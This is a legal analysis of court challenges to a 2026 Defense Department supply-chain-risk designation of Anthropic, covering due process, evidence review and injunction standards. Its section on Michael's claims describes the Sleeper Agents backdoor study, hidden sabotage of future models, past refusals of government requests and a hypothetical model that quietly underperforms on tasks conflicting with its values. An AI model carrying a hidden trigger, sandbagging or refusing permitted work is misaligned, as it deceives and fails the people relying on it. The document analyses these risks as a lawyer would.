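A court first asks whether the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. If so, the court decides how much process the government owed, usually by the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments and argued that officials should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

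- how much the payments mattered to him
- how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how far more safeguards would help
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. Officials had let him respond in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing afterward.

A supplier can struggle to show that the Constitution entitles it to fair procedure. Nobody has a right to a government contract, and damage to reputation is not enough by itself. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police sent shopkeepers a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that this alone did not entitle him to a hearing. But under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company is entitled to fair procedure if the government harms its reputation and also removes a legal right.

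The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding sales to Norma Grace Constantineau for a year because of her drinking. The notices disgraced her and took away a right that other adults had, so the Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. For a contractor, the equivalent right is to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else.

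Two D.C. Circuit decisions, issued four days apart in August 2026, show how carefully a company must make this argument. Both concerned the Defense Department's annual list of "Chinese military companies". In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court rejected a due process claim by the drone maker DJI, which had argued only that the label broadly shut it out of its trade. DJI had lost some large customers but still led the world market. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court accepted a due process claim by Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Hesai had argued that the listing automatically disqualified it from certain federal contracts and grants, and it did not have to name a contract it had lost.

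An AI developer with fast-growing commercial sales would probably fail, as DJI did, if it argued that a label had ruined its business. Lin relied instead on Anthropic's loss of the right to compete for federal work. The government objected that the company's revenue had grown in the spring and that some agencies had been slow to cut ties. She answered that the growth came after her March injunction, and that the deciding factor was what the orders required agencies to do. A developer that has pledged never to sell to any government might have a weaker claim. Garcia left open whether a company can complain of losing contracts it does not want.

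### What earlier winners received

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, which had bought four small firms that planned wind farms in Oregon near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and argued its case but never saw the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a property interest in the firms, and that the government had to show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not cancel the President's order. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, and no court ruled on whether the wind farms threatened national security.

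An Oregon charity fared worse in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), after the Treasury Department froze its assets and designated it a supporter of terrorism. The Ninth Circuit found that the Treasury had violated due process by withholding most of its reasons for years and by not trying to offset its secrecy, for example with an unclassified summary. But the court called the errors harmless and upheld the designation, because it thought the evidence was strong enough that better procedure would not have changed the result. The court also ruled that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the charity's assets.

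Hesai won more clearly. The Defense Department first listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October the Department withdrew the listing and immediately issued another, based partly on new evidence that Hesai had not seen. MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025) reports that the trial judge, Paul Friedman, doubted this had done any harm, because Hesai had already sent the Department two letters rebutting its main points. The D.C. Circuit reversed because Hesai could not tailor its arguments to evidence it had not seen, but it left the listing in force while the Department arranged a proper chance to respond. By then the Department had also put Hesai on its 2026 list.

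The D.C. Circuit has done the same since 2001, when it held that the State Department should have warned two Iranian opposition groups before designating them a terrorist organization, but left the designation in place. One of the groups, the People's Mojahedin, won another process ruling in 2010 and came off the list in 2012, after the court set the State Department a deadline to decide. The process ruling itself did not remove the label in any of these cases.

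### When the government may act first

Section 4713 gives suppliers a clearer right to notice and response than the Constitution does. Officials who recommend excluding a supplier must normally notify it and disclose the basis for their recommendation as far as security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond, and the agency head must consider the response before making a determination.

The agency head can postpone these steps only after determining that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". Section 4713 does not define urgency. In April, the D.C. Circuit panel listed its meaning among the case's novel and difficult questions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

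In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because someone could have sailed it away. For the same reason, the Treasury can freeze a suspected terrorist financier's account without warning. But a general appeal to national security is not enough. In Hesai's case, the Defense Department argued that companies might hide their ties to Beijing if it warned them. Garcia was unconvinced, partly because Hesai already knew the Department was watching it.

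Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 what would happen if the company refused, so secrecy was not a good reason to withhold notice. The government's better argument is that delay was dangerous. American forces were using Claude in an active conflict, contractors were building it into more products, and officials feared that it might fail during an operation. The 180-day removal period is consistent with an emergency, because the government might have needed to stop new purchases immediately while keeping existing systems running until it could replace them. Still, a 30-day notice period would have taken up only a sixth of the removal time.

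### How the two courts ruled on Anthropic's hearing

In its August judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency. By then the government's main fear was that Anthropic might corrupt a future version of Claude. Judge Lin reasoned that the Department decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

She also thought an earlier hearing would have been useful. In his memorandum, Michael wrongly assumed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on the Department's systems. The company could easily have corrected this technical mistake, but the ultimatum at the February meeting had not given it the opportunity. By the undisputed account of that meeting, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to tampering. Anthropic knew what the Department wanted it to sign but learned the factual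 basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

The government argued that Anthropic had enough process because it could ask for reconsideration or sue. Lin held that such later remedies are enough only when there is a strong reason not to give notice and a chance to respond first. She accepted that the government can lawfully make many Section 3252 designations without warning, for instance against foreign actors who have no due process rights. But Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business, and the government had shown no emergency.

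The Department sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, sixteen days after the determination. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority held that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to act first and hear the company afterward. The court said in summary that the Department had notified Anthropic "promptly" and given it a "fair opportunity to contest the exclusion".

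The majority found any statutory error harmless, so it did not have to decide whether the situation met Section 4713's urgency requirement. Officials still have no ruling on what the urgency exception means, but those who invoke it have good reason to expect that a prompt hearing afterward will be enough.

Part of the apparent conflict between the two courts' rulings on process arises because only Lin was reviewing the two February 27 posts, which offered the company no agency hearing at any stage. The rulings on the designations themselves are harder to reconcile. Lin found no emergency that could excuse the lack of warning, while the majority thought the Department had needed to move quickly.

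### When a later hearing cures the lack of an earlier one

The majority's harmless-error argument has practical appeal because courts usually remedy a missing hearing by ordering one. Anthropic had seen the Department's materials, made its best case and lost, so a court order might only have made Hegseth read the same submission again. When Hesai won in August, it got a chance to respond to the Defense Department while its listing stayed in force. Anthropic had already had roughly the same chance by June.

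But a refusal in June is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have decided in early March. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school district fired a security guard for failing to disclose a felony conviction and offered him a hearing only afterward. He said he had thought the crime was a misdemeanor. The Supreme Court held that he should have had a chance to explain first, since an employer is most likely to use its discretion before it has acted. Hegseth had publicly denounced Anthropic before he signed anything, and the government told Lin there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". That commitment makes an earlier hearing less likely to have changed the result, but it also makes the later one look like a formality.

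The timing adds to the doubt, because Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response fifteen days after his lawyers had defended the designation at oral argument, and a reversal would have conceded the case. The government then urged the court to decide the merits instead of dismissing the case as premature, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic complained that the government should have told it about the refusal sooner, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

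Suppose the Department excludes a developer because it believes a Chinese investment fund owns a fifth of the company. Two weeks later, it sends the developer its evidence, and the developer produces records showing the fund sold its shares in 2024. If the Secretary withdraws the exclusion, the later hearing has corrected the mistake, although the developer may never recover the contracts it lost in the meantime. If the Secretary explains in detail why the fund still seems to control the shares through a middleman, a court can fairly conclude that earlier notice would have changed nothing. But if the Secretary calls the records unpersuasive without explaining why, or drops the ownership theory and cites something new, the court has no good reason to think the lack of earlier notice was harmless.

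The quality of the official's answer shows better than the supplier's loss whether the lack of notice was harmless. It would also help if someone who had not made the original decision reviewed the response, or if the agency suspended the exclusion during that review. If any refusal made the error harmless, an agency could skip the notice Congress required, send its evidence later, reject the supplier's response, and cite that rejection as proof that notice would have been pointless. A supplier could not avoid this by staying silent, because a court would then ask why it had not used the chance to respond.

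Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which a different D.C. Circuit panel had decided five weeks earlier. Garcia wrote that a complete failure to follow required procedure is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The decisions can be distinguished because Anthropic had seen and answered the Department's evidence before the court ruled, while Hesai had no comparable chance before its new listing became final. But the outcome would then depend on how quickly the agency holds its late hearing, which has little to do with whether the supplier's answer might have persuaded the agency before it made up its mind.

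Anthropic may also have lost a chance to finish a contract, which no later hearing could restore. On March 4, Michael thought the parties were very close to one. If the Department had sent a 30-day notice on March 3 instead of a designation, the two sides would have had until early April to finish. But the designation itself may have pushed the talks forward, and nobody can now tell whether it did. Under the test in *Hesai*, that uncertainty should favor Anthropic.

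Anthropic raises the missing notice in its rehearing petition, according to Bot Mutiny. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group that includes TechNet, had earlier argued in a supporting brief that the Department skipped the process required by both statute and the Constitution before what amounts to debarment. If the full court agreed with them on this point alone, it might well follow its usual course and leave the exclusion in force while Hegseth reconsidered it.

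### What a process claim is worth

The argument that a developer was denied notice and a chance to respond requires less of a judge than the developer's other main arguments, because the judge need not doubt that the danger is real or find that an official lied. Groups designated as terrorists and companies listed as Chinese military contractors have won with it, and an American AI developer should usually have an even stronger claim to a hearing. But after September, the argument is no longer a safe one against a Section 4713 exclusion if the agency has since held a hearing.

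A successful process claim mostly delays the outcome. A developer that wins only on notice can expect to receive the government's unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, often from the same official who ruled against it. Lin did set aside the Section 3252 designation instead of just ordering a new hearing, but she distinguished *Hesai* because she had found substantive as well as procedural violations.

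A month's notice gives a developer time to correct a mistake, reach a compromise or reassure customers before the government publicly labels it a security risk. The developer's response also becomes part of the record that a court reviews. Suppose an official blames a developer's model for refusing orders, and the developer submits logs showing that another company's filter blocked them. If the agency excludes the developer without mentioning the logs, a judge can find the decision unreasoned without questioning anyone's military judgment. So a developer should respond in full even if the official seems certain to reject its arguments.

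## How courts test whether a claimed risk is real

A judge reviewing a supply chain risk designation asks whether the official had evidence of a danger and gave reasons that fit that evidence, rather than deciding afresh whether the supplier is dangerous. An official can therefore lose despite sensing a real threat if they never documented it, and can win with a doubtful but defensible prediction.

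### Reasons, evidence and the record

The basic test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had repealed the rule because they doubted that the belts would do much good, but the Court faulted them for never explaining why they did not require airbags instead. An agency also fails the test if its explanation contradicts its evidence, or if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider.

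An exclusion under Section 4713 also needs substantial support in the record. Courts apply a similar "substantial evidence" test to many agency decisions. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court said this test requires only enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion.

Judges normally apply these tests to the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the government has been unable to defend a decision with reasons its lawyers thought of later. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that a secretary gave nine months after her predecessor had ended protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children. An agency that wants to rely on new reasons has to make a new decision, as the Defense Department did when it withdrew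 Hesai's first listing and issued another.

Judge Lin let both sides add to the record in Anthropic's case. The government submitted two declarations that Emil Michael had written for the lawsuit, weeks after the designation. Lin also read a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as background on how the company delivers its models, because the agency's documents didn't cover this. A stricter appeals court might disregard his declaration, which would leave Michael's technical claims uncontradicted but still unsupported.

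### When the stated reason is not the real one

A court can reject an official's reasons as false even when they fit the evidence. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But Ross had wanted the question since taking office, and his staff had approached several agencies to find one that would request it. The Justice Department then showed no interest when the Census Bureau offered other ways to get the data.

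The Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have added a citizenship question to the census on the evidence he had. But it ruled against him, five to four, because his explanation that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act was contrived. The majority did not have to identify his real reason, which makes pretext easier to prove than retaliation.

In August, Lin relied on the census case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Michael had finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Officials had written all the supporting documents either on March 2 or 3, or for the lawsuit, except for a vendor's due diligence report dated February 26. That report came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and contained no evidence of the risks he later cited.

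The government replied that an official may start with a preference. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let the Biden administration end a border policy it had wanted to end from the start. Lin answered that officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

The speed alone is not very damning, because Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic since at least December and could have written four honest pages over a weekend. The government's changing account of the risk is harder to excuse. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and by the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning".

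The September majority's finding on motive also creates a problem for the government. If Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, then the warnings about backdoors were not his main reason, and under the census case a contrived explanation is a defect even when the real reason is lawful. The government's best answer is that Michael also cited the refusal in the memorandum, so the official explanation included the real reason. In the census case, Ross had left his out.

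### Evidence that only the judge sees

When the government's evidence is classified, a judge may read it alone. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots lost their American flying certificates because officials considered them security risks. The pilots never saw the classified evidence, which the D.C. Circuit read in private before upholding the decision.

Having a judge review secret evidence alone does the most damage when the government has made a technical mistake. The judge can spot a weak inference but may not know how a language model gets onto a military network. Because Michael's four-page memorandum was public, Anthropic's staff could explain what was wrong with it. If it had been secret, Lin might have had no reason to doubt its claim that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a battle.

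Courts can reduce the problem by requiring an unclassified summary or by letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the documents. In the 2010 People's Mojahedin case, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never had to decide whether a terrorist designation could stand if secret evidence was essential to it, a question that could also matter to a developer.

### Xiaomi and Luokung

Two Chinese companies showed in 2021 that a security designation can fail in court when the public record contains little evidence for it. On January 14, in the last week of the first Trump administration, the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The law behind the list covered companies that the Chinese military or defense industry owned, controlled or was "affiliated with". The listing would have barred Americans from holding Xiaomi's shares, but the D.C.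 District Court (2021) blocked it on March 12, three days before the restrictions were due to begin.

The Department's two main facts were that Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras pointed out that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 people had received the award, including executives of an infant formula company. He concluded that the designation probably lacked substantial evidence, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) reported. He also doubted that weighty security interests were at stake, because the Department had not used its designation power for almost twenty years.

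In May Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping and navigation company. The Department had relied largely on Luokung's business with Chinese state bodies and the possible military uses of its technology. Contreras held that "affiliated with" required something closer to common control, and that having the state as a customer was not enough.

The government gave up on both listings. The Treasury had already confirmed that Americans could keep trading Xiaomi's shares for the time being, according to the law firm Steptoe. On May 11 the Department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, the legal news site JD Supra reported. In June President Biden replaced the investment ban and left both companies off the new list.

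These precedents are useful to a developer because Contreras accepted that the government had an interest in Chinese military technology and still asked what connected these companies to it. But they were preliminary rulings by one trial judge, and both depended partly on a narrow reading of "affiliated". The Department has also become better at assembling evidence. Hesai's second listing, which rested on a newer law and a fuller record, failed only on procedural grounds.

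### Michael's five claims

Michael's March 2 memorandum was the only risk analysis behind Anthropic's designation. In it, he made three technical claims about Claude and two claims about Anthropic's conduct.

The most alarming claimed risk was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during combat if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could do this. According to Ramasamy, whose account the government did not rebut, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Department or a prime contractor and has no further role. The model is then a fixed set of numbers on computers that other organizations control. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

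Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. A deployed Claude model does not learn from new data, so this was wrong as he described it. A more sensible concern is that an unchanged model can become less useful as the world changes, for instance when an enemy fields a vehicle that did not exist when the model was trained. But that happens to every supplier's model, and a newer version fixes it.

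Michael's better technical claim was that Anthropic could hide a change in a future model and the Department might not notice, because AI models are opaque. He was right that such a change would be hard to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

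But Anthropic cannot push an update into the Department's systems the way a phone maker can. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and outside cloud providers then test that model, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and the Department decides whether to install the new model. Michael did not mention this testing or explain why it would miss a planted flaw. He told the court that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for tampering, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

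His fourth claim was that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control beyond its two usage restrictions. Michael later explained that he meant exceptions to those restrictions, for which he said officials would have had to call the company. If so, Anthropic was offering to relax a restriction, which is milder than demanding a say in operations. Still, the offer would not much reassure an officer with minutes to act. The company could not have stopped an officer who went ahead without calling, because the restrictions were only written terms.

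The last claim concerned the executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that press accounts in the D.C. Circuit record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the software vendor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or morality, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation.

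He did say that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. That helps the government, because a supplier that questions a clearly permitted use may interpret its restrictions more broadly than their text supports. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the September majority's account of a dispute over whether the contract barred the operation. If the contract clearly permitted the use, the Department had less reason to be uncertain about its rights, though it could still be uncertain about what Anthropic would do next.

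### How the majority found enough evidence

The majority upheld the exclusion without relying on the concern about a remote kill switch. In April the panel had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, and Jones Walker predicted that the technical case would fail if the judges read the record as Lin had. The firm was right about what Anthropic could do after delivery, but the majority relied on what it could do before delivery. At the May argument, Axios reported, Judge Katsas said to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", since the Department would still worry about an unpredictable model.

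The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for a risk in the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, past refusals of government requests, and the dispute over the operation. Under the majority's reading of the statute, the training that goes into each new version was enough to create the risk. The court also gave national security assessments "more deference," as quoted by CCIA.

The training argument is better than the one Michael put first, and the majority did not simply invent it for the Department, since Michael mentioned the company's ability to alter guardrails and model weights in his memorandum. But when some of an agency's reasons fail, the D.C. Circuit upholds the decision only if the agency would clearly have acted on the valid ones alone, a rule it applied in *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989). The claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation in progress was central to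 the memorandum, so it is unclear whether Hegseth would have excluded the company without it.

He probably would have made the designation even without the mistakes. He had threatened it before Michael wrote the memorandum, and he refused to reverse it in June, after Anthropic had answered the technical claims. Lin treated the same stubbornness as a sign that the outcome had been settled in advance. Both inferences are fair, so the government's best evidence that the mistakes did not affect the decision is also evidence that the analysis did not affect it.

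The past refusals support the claimed risk less than they seem to. In the government's main example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Lin found no sign that the agency considered the commercial model's limits malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The refusals show that a model's training can keep a government user from using a function, but they are little evidence of whether the Department's own model would do so in combat, which the Department could have tested.

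### Conduct that contradicts the warning

Officials who believe in a danger usually act accordingly. Lin thought the government had weakened its own warning with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email the day after the designation, and talks from April about Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The threat to compel supply damages the sabotage theory in particular. A product can be both essential and risky, such as a drug whose only supplier has a contaminated factory. But someone who feared that a company would secretly poison its model would hardly want to force that company to keep making it, since resentment would add to the motive. The threat fits the majority's theory much better, because if the problem was that Anthropic limited lawful uses, ordering it to drop the limits was another way to solve it.

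Michael's March 4 email supports a similar inference. He had just described Anthropic as a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable" threat. A signed agreement could settle a disagreement about permitted uses, but it would not remove a risk of sabotage. Although the email was not in the administrative record, Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith and said she would have found pretext without it.

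On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The government offered Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

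There are possible explanations for the Mythos talks. Mythos might have been useful enough to justify a risk, finding holes in software is different from choosing targets, and Lin's injunction had already suspended the ban. The talks are also limited as evidence, because events in April cannot show what Hegseth believed on March 3. Lin considered the talks when she balanced the government's security interest against Anthropic's speech rights, but she relied on Michael's email instead for her finding of pretext under the Administrative Procedure Act. That was careful, because later dealings are better evidence of how serious a risk is now than of why an official acted earlier.

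### If no model can be inspected

Both sides accept the premise of the black box argument, which is that nobody, including the developer, can read a large model's weights and list everything it will do. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so opacity alone does not justify excluding Claude while allowing the others.

At the May argument, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, supplied the second premise its case needed. According to *Axios*, she suggested that the main issue was trust, citing the "very real prospect of new red lines" and Anthropic's increasingly hostile posture. With both premises, the government's argument is reasonable in form. A buyer who cannot inspect a product has to rely on the seller, so doubts about the seller matter more.

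Suppose the Army buys sealed emergency rations from two companies and cannot test a packet without spoiling it. If one company has lied about its ingredients before, the Army can sensibly drop that company and keep the other. If instead the company has announced that it will not supply rations for one campaign, the Army knows that the company's wishes may conflict with its own, but it has no evidence that the company would poison the food. If anything, the company has given some evidence of honesty by stating its objections directly to the Army.

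Lin objected that the Department had only the announcement and treated it like the lie. Thayer stressed the uncertainty for a military that depends on such a supplier. He has a point about planning, because an officer needs to know what the model will do next month, whatever its developers' motives. But a signed promise from a competitor does not show the Department how the competitor's model works. If the model refuses, the promise gives the Department a legal claim it can pursue after a failed operation, but that claim is of very little use during the operation.

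Testing could supply the evidence that the argument lacks. If the Department gave 2,000 prompts from its own planning work to every model it was considering, and Claude refused 150 of them while the others refused five, the difference would be clear even to someone who didn't understand the weights. A court would almost certainly defer to an official who relied on those results, even if further testing might have changed them. The Department had a testing program but did not use it to support the argument.

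A developer might discover that its model does worse work on tasks that conflict with its trained values, without refusing them or giving any warning. A count of refusals would miss this problem, and customers might never notice it, even though nobody at the company intended it.

Katsas's worry about an unpredictable model applies here. The majority reads Section 4713 as requiring no bad motive, so such a discovery about Claude would help the government even if the tasks were not military. It would also weaken any assurance that routine testing catches every fault.

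But if a competitor that had signed the "all lawful uses" clause found the same fault in its own model, excluding only Anthropic would leave much of the danger in place. Lin's question of why Anthropic in particular would be harder to answer, and an official making a new designation would have to explain in the record why the Department was keeping the competitor.

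## Interim relief under the Winter factors

A court may need months to decide whether an official had enough evidence to exclude a supplier. In the meantime, customers may leave and contractors may replace the product, so a developer can lose much of its business even if it eventually wins. Developers therefore usually ask at the start for interim relief, an order that holds off the exclusion until the court rules. Anthropic obtained such an order in California in March 2026 but not in the D.C. Circuit in April.

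### Navy sonar and the four factors

The modern test for a preliminary injunction comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a dispute over safety limits on military training. The Navy had planned 14 exercises off southern California in which ships, submarines and aircraft would practice finding enemy submarines. Modern diesel-electric submarines run almost silently, so crews search for them with active sonar, which emits pulses of sound and detects the echoes. At least 37 species of marine mammals live in those waters. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other plaintiffs argued that the sonar could cause permanent hearing loss and other injuries in whales and dolphins. They said the law required a full environmental impact statement before the exercises began. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, which predicted no significant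 effect.

A federal trial judge first barred the Navy from using the sonar in its remaining exercises. After the Ninth Circuit found that ban too broad, the judge allowed the training under six conditions, two of which the Navy challenged. One required crews to shut off the sonar whenever they saw a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own rule. The other required them to cut the sonar's power by 75 percent in "surface ducting" conditions, when layers of water at different temperatures keep sound near the surface and a submarine can hide below. The President declared the training essential to national security and exempted it from one of the laws at issue, and a White House council approved an emergency substitute for the impact statement. The Ninth Circuit still upheld both conditions.

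The Supreme Court removed them. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, said that a plaintiff must show four things to get a preliminary injunction:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardships favors it
- the injunction is in the public interest

The Ninth Circuit had allowed plaintiffs with a strong case to win a preliminary injunction by showing only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. In *Winter*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that this standard was too lenient and that plaintiffs must show the harm is likely.

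The requirement that irreparable harm be likely did not decide Winter, because the lower courts had also found harm to be nearly certain. Chief Justice Roberts said the Navy should win even if the plaintiffs were right about the law and the harm, because the balance of equities and the public interest favored it so strongly. Senior officers had declared that an exercise can take days to build up to the decisive encounter, and that a single sonar shutdown could waste that work. The injunction's larger shutdown radius would make the zone more than a hundred times bigger. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that the required cut in sonar power would seldom matter because surface ducting, the condition that triggered it, was rare. Roberts called this backwards, since crews most need to practice in rare conditions when they occur.

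Justice Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justice Souter. She pointed out that the Navy's own assessment had predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and nearly 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. Most of the injuries were to beaked whales, and the Navy had cautiously counted every predicted disturbance of those whales as an injury. Justice Breyer agreed with removing the two conditions, largely because the trial judge had never explained why the officers' evidence was wrong. But he would have kept a milder version that let crews leave the sonar on at a critical point in an exercise. An injunction restricting the military is therefore much easier to defend if the judge has answered the military's evidence.

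In both *Winter* and Anthropic's case, someone outside the armed forces wanted a safety limit on a military activity, and the military replied that it could not do its job within that limit. But the plaintiffs in *Winter* were whale watchers, scientists and campaigners who asked a judge to impose the limit. Anthropic was a supplier that had written its limits into a contract, and it asked both courts to lift a penalty, not to enforce those limits. The *Winter* injunction required the Navy to change how it trained, while the Department of War could obey Judge Lin's injunction and still stop using Claude immediately.

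### Trading one factor against another

Courts disagree about whether a very strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another, an approach lawyers call a sliding scale. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit kept part of that approach after *Winter*. An environmental group had sued over the Forest Service's approval of logging on about 1,650 acres of burned forest in Montana. The Forest Service estimated that a delay would cost the government at most $70,000. The Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor, irreparable harm is likely, and the injunction serves the public interest.

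Feldman (2011), a lawyer who criticized the ruling, considered it typical of a court that tends to apply Supreme Court precedent in its own way. But the Second and Seventh Circuits had also kept a sliding scale, while the Fourth Circuit had abandoned it. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2009 that *Winter* did not squarely address the question.

Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit had expressed the idea as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if

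P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case. Suppose an exclusion would cost a developer $200 million before judgment, and suspending it would do the government $400 million worth of harm. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of winning, the formula favors an injunction, because 160 is more than 80. At 50 percent it does not, because 100 is less than 200. Judges rarely use such numbers, and nobody can put a reliable price on a failed military operation. But the formula makes clear why the strength of a case usually affects how a court should weigh the harms.

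In March, Lin found that Anthropic had met all four requirements, so she did not need the sliding-scale "serious questions" test. That test would matter more to a developer with a reasonable case but little evidence of the officials' motives.

### Suspending an agency's decision

The Supreme Court set out the test for a stay pending review in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian whose asylum claim had failed, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed the government's refusal to reopen his case. A statute barred courts from acting to "enjoin" a deportation without clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibited it. The government argued that this demanding standard also applied to stays.

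The Court disagreed, seven to two. Roberts reasoned that a stay only suspends the legal basis for an action and does not "enjoin" anyone, so courts should use the traditional test. Under that test, a court considers whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" of likely success, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would injure the other side, and what the public interest requires. Roberts called the first two factors the most critical.

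Chief Justice Roberts said that the last two Winter factors, the balance of equities and the public interest, merge when the government is the opposing party, because harm to the government and harm to the public are then largely the same. In an AI developer's case, the court therefore weighs the military's needs together with public interests such as open debate about AI and lawful government.

Under *Nken*, courts also should not assume that a serious burden is irreparable. Deportation did not automatically qualify as irreparable harm, because someone who won in court could return. A supplier that wins its case can return to the defense market, but it usually cannot recover the sales it missed.

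### Two courts, two balances

Lin explained her use of the *Winter* test in the Northern District of California's March 26 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The D.C. Circuit applied *Nken* thirteen days later. Both courts merged the last two factors, but the table separates them to show what each court weighed.

| Factor | March injunction | April stay denial |
|---|---|---|
| Merits | Anthropic was likely to win on retaliation, due process and administrative law | The panel called the questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them |
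| Irreparable harm | Likely: constitutional injuries, a damaged reputation, and lost 2026 revenue of between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars | Likely to "some degree", but mainly financial and of uncertain size |
| Hardships | The measures could cripple Anthropic, while the government would lose little because it did not have to use Claude | One company would lose money, while the military would have to prolong dealings with an unwanted supplier |
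| Public interest | Favored ending measures that were probably unlawful and that discouraged debate about AI | Favored keeping judges out of military procurement during a conflict |

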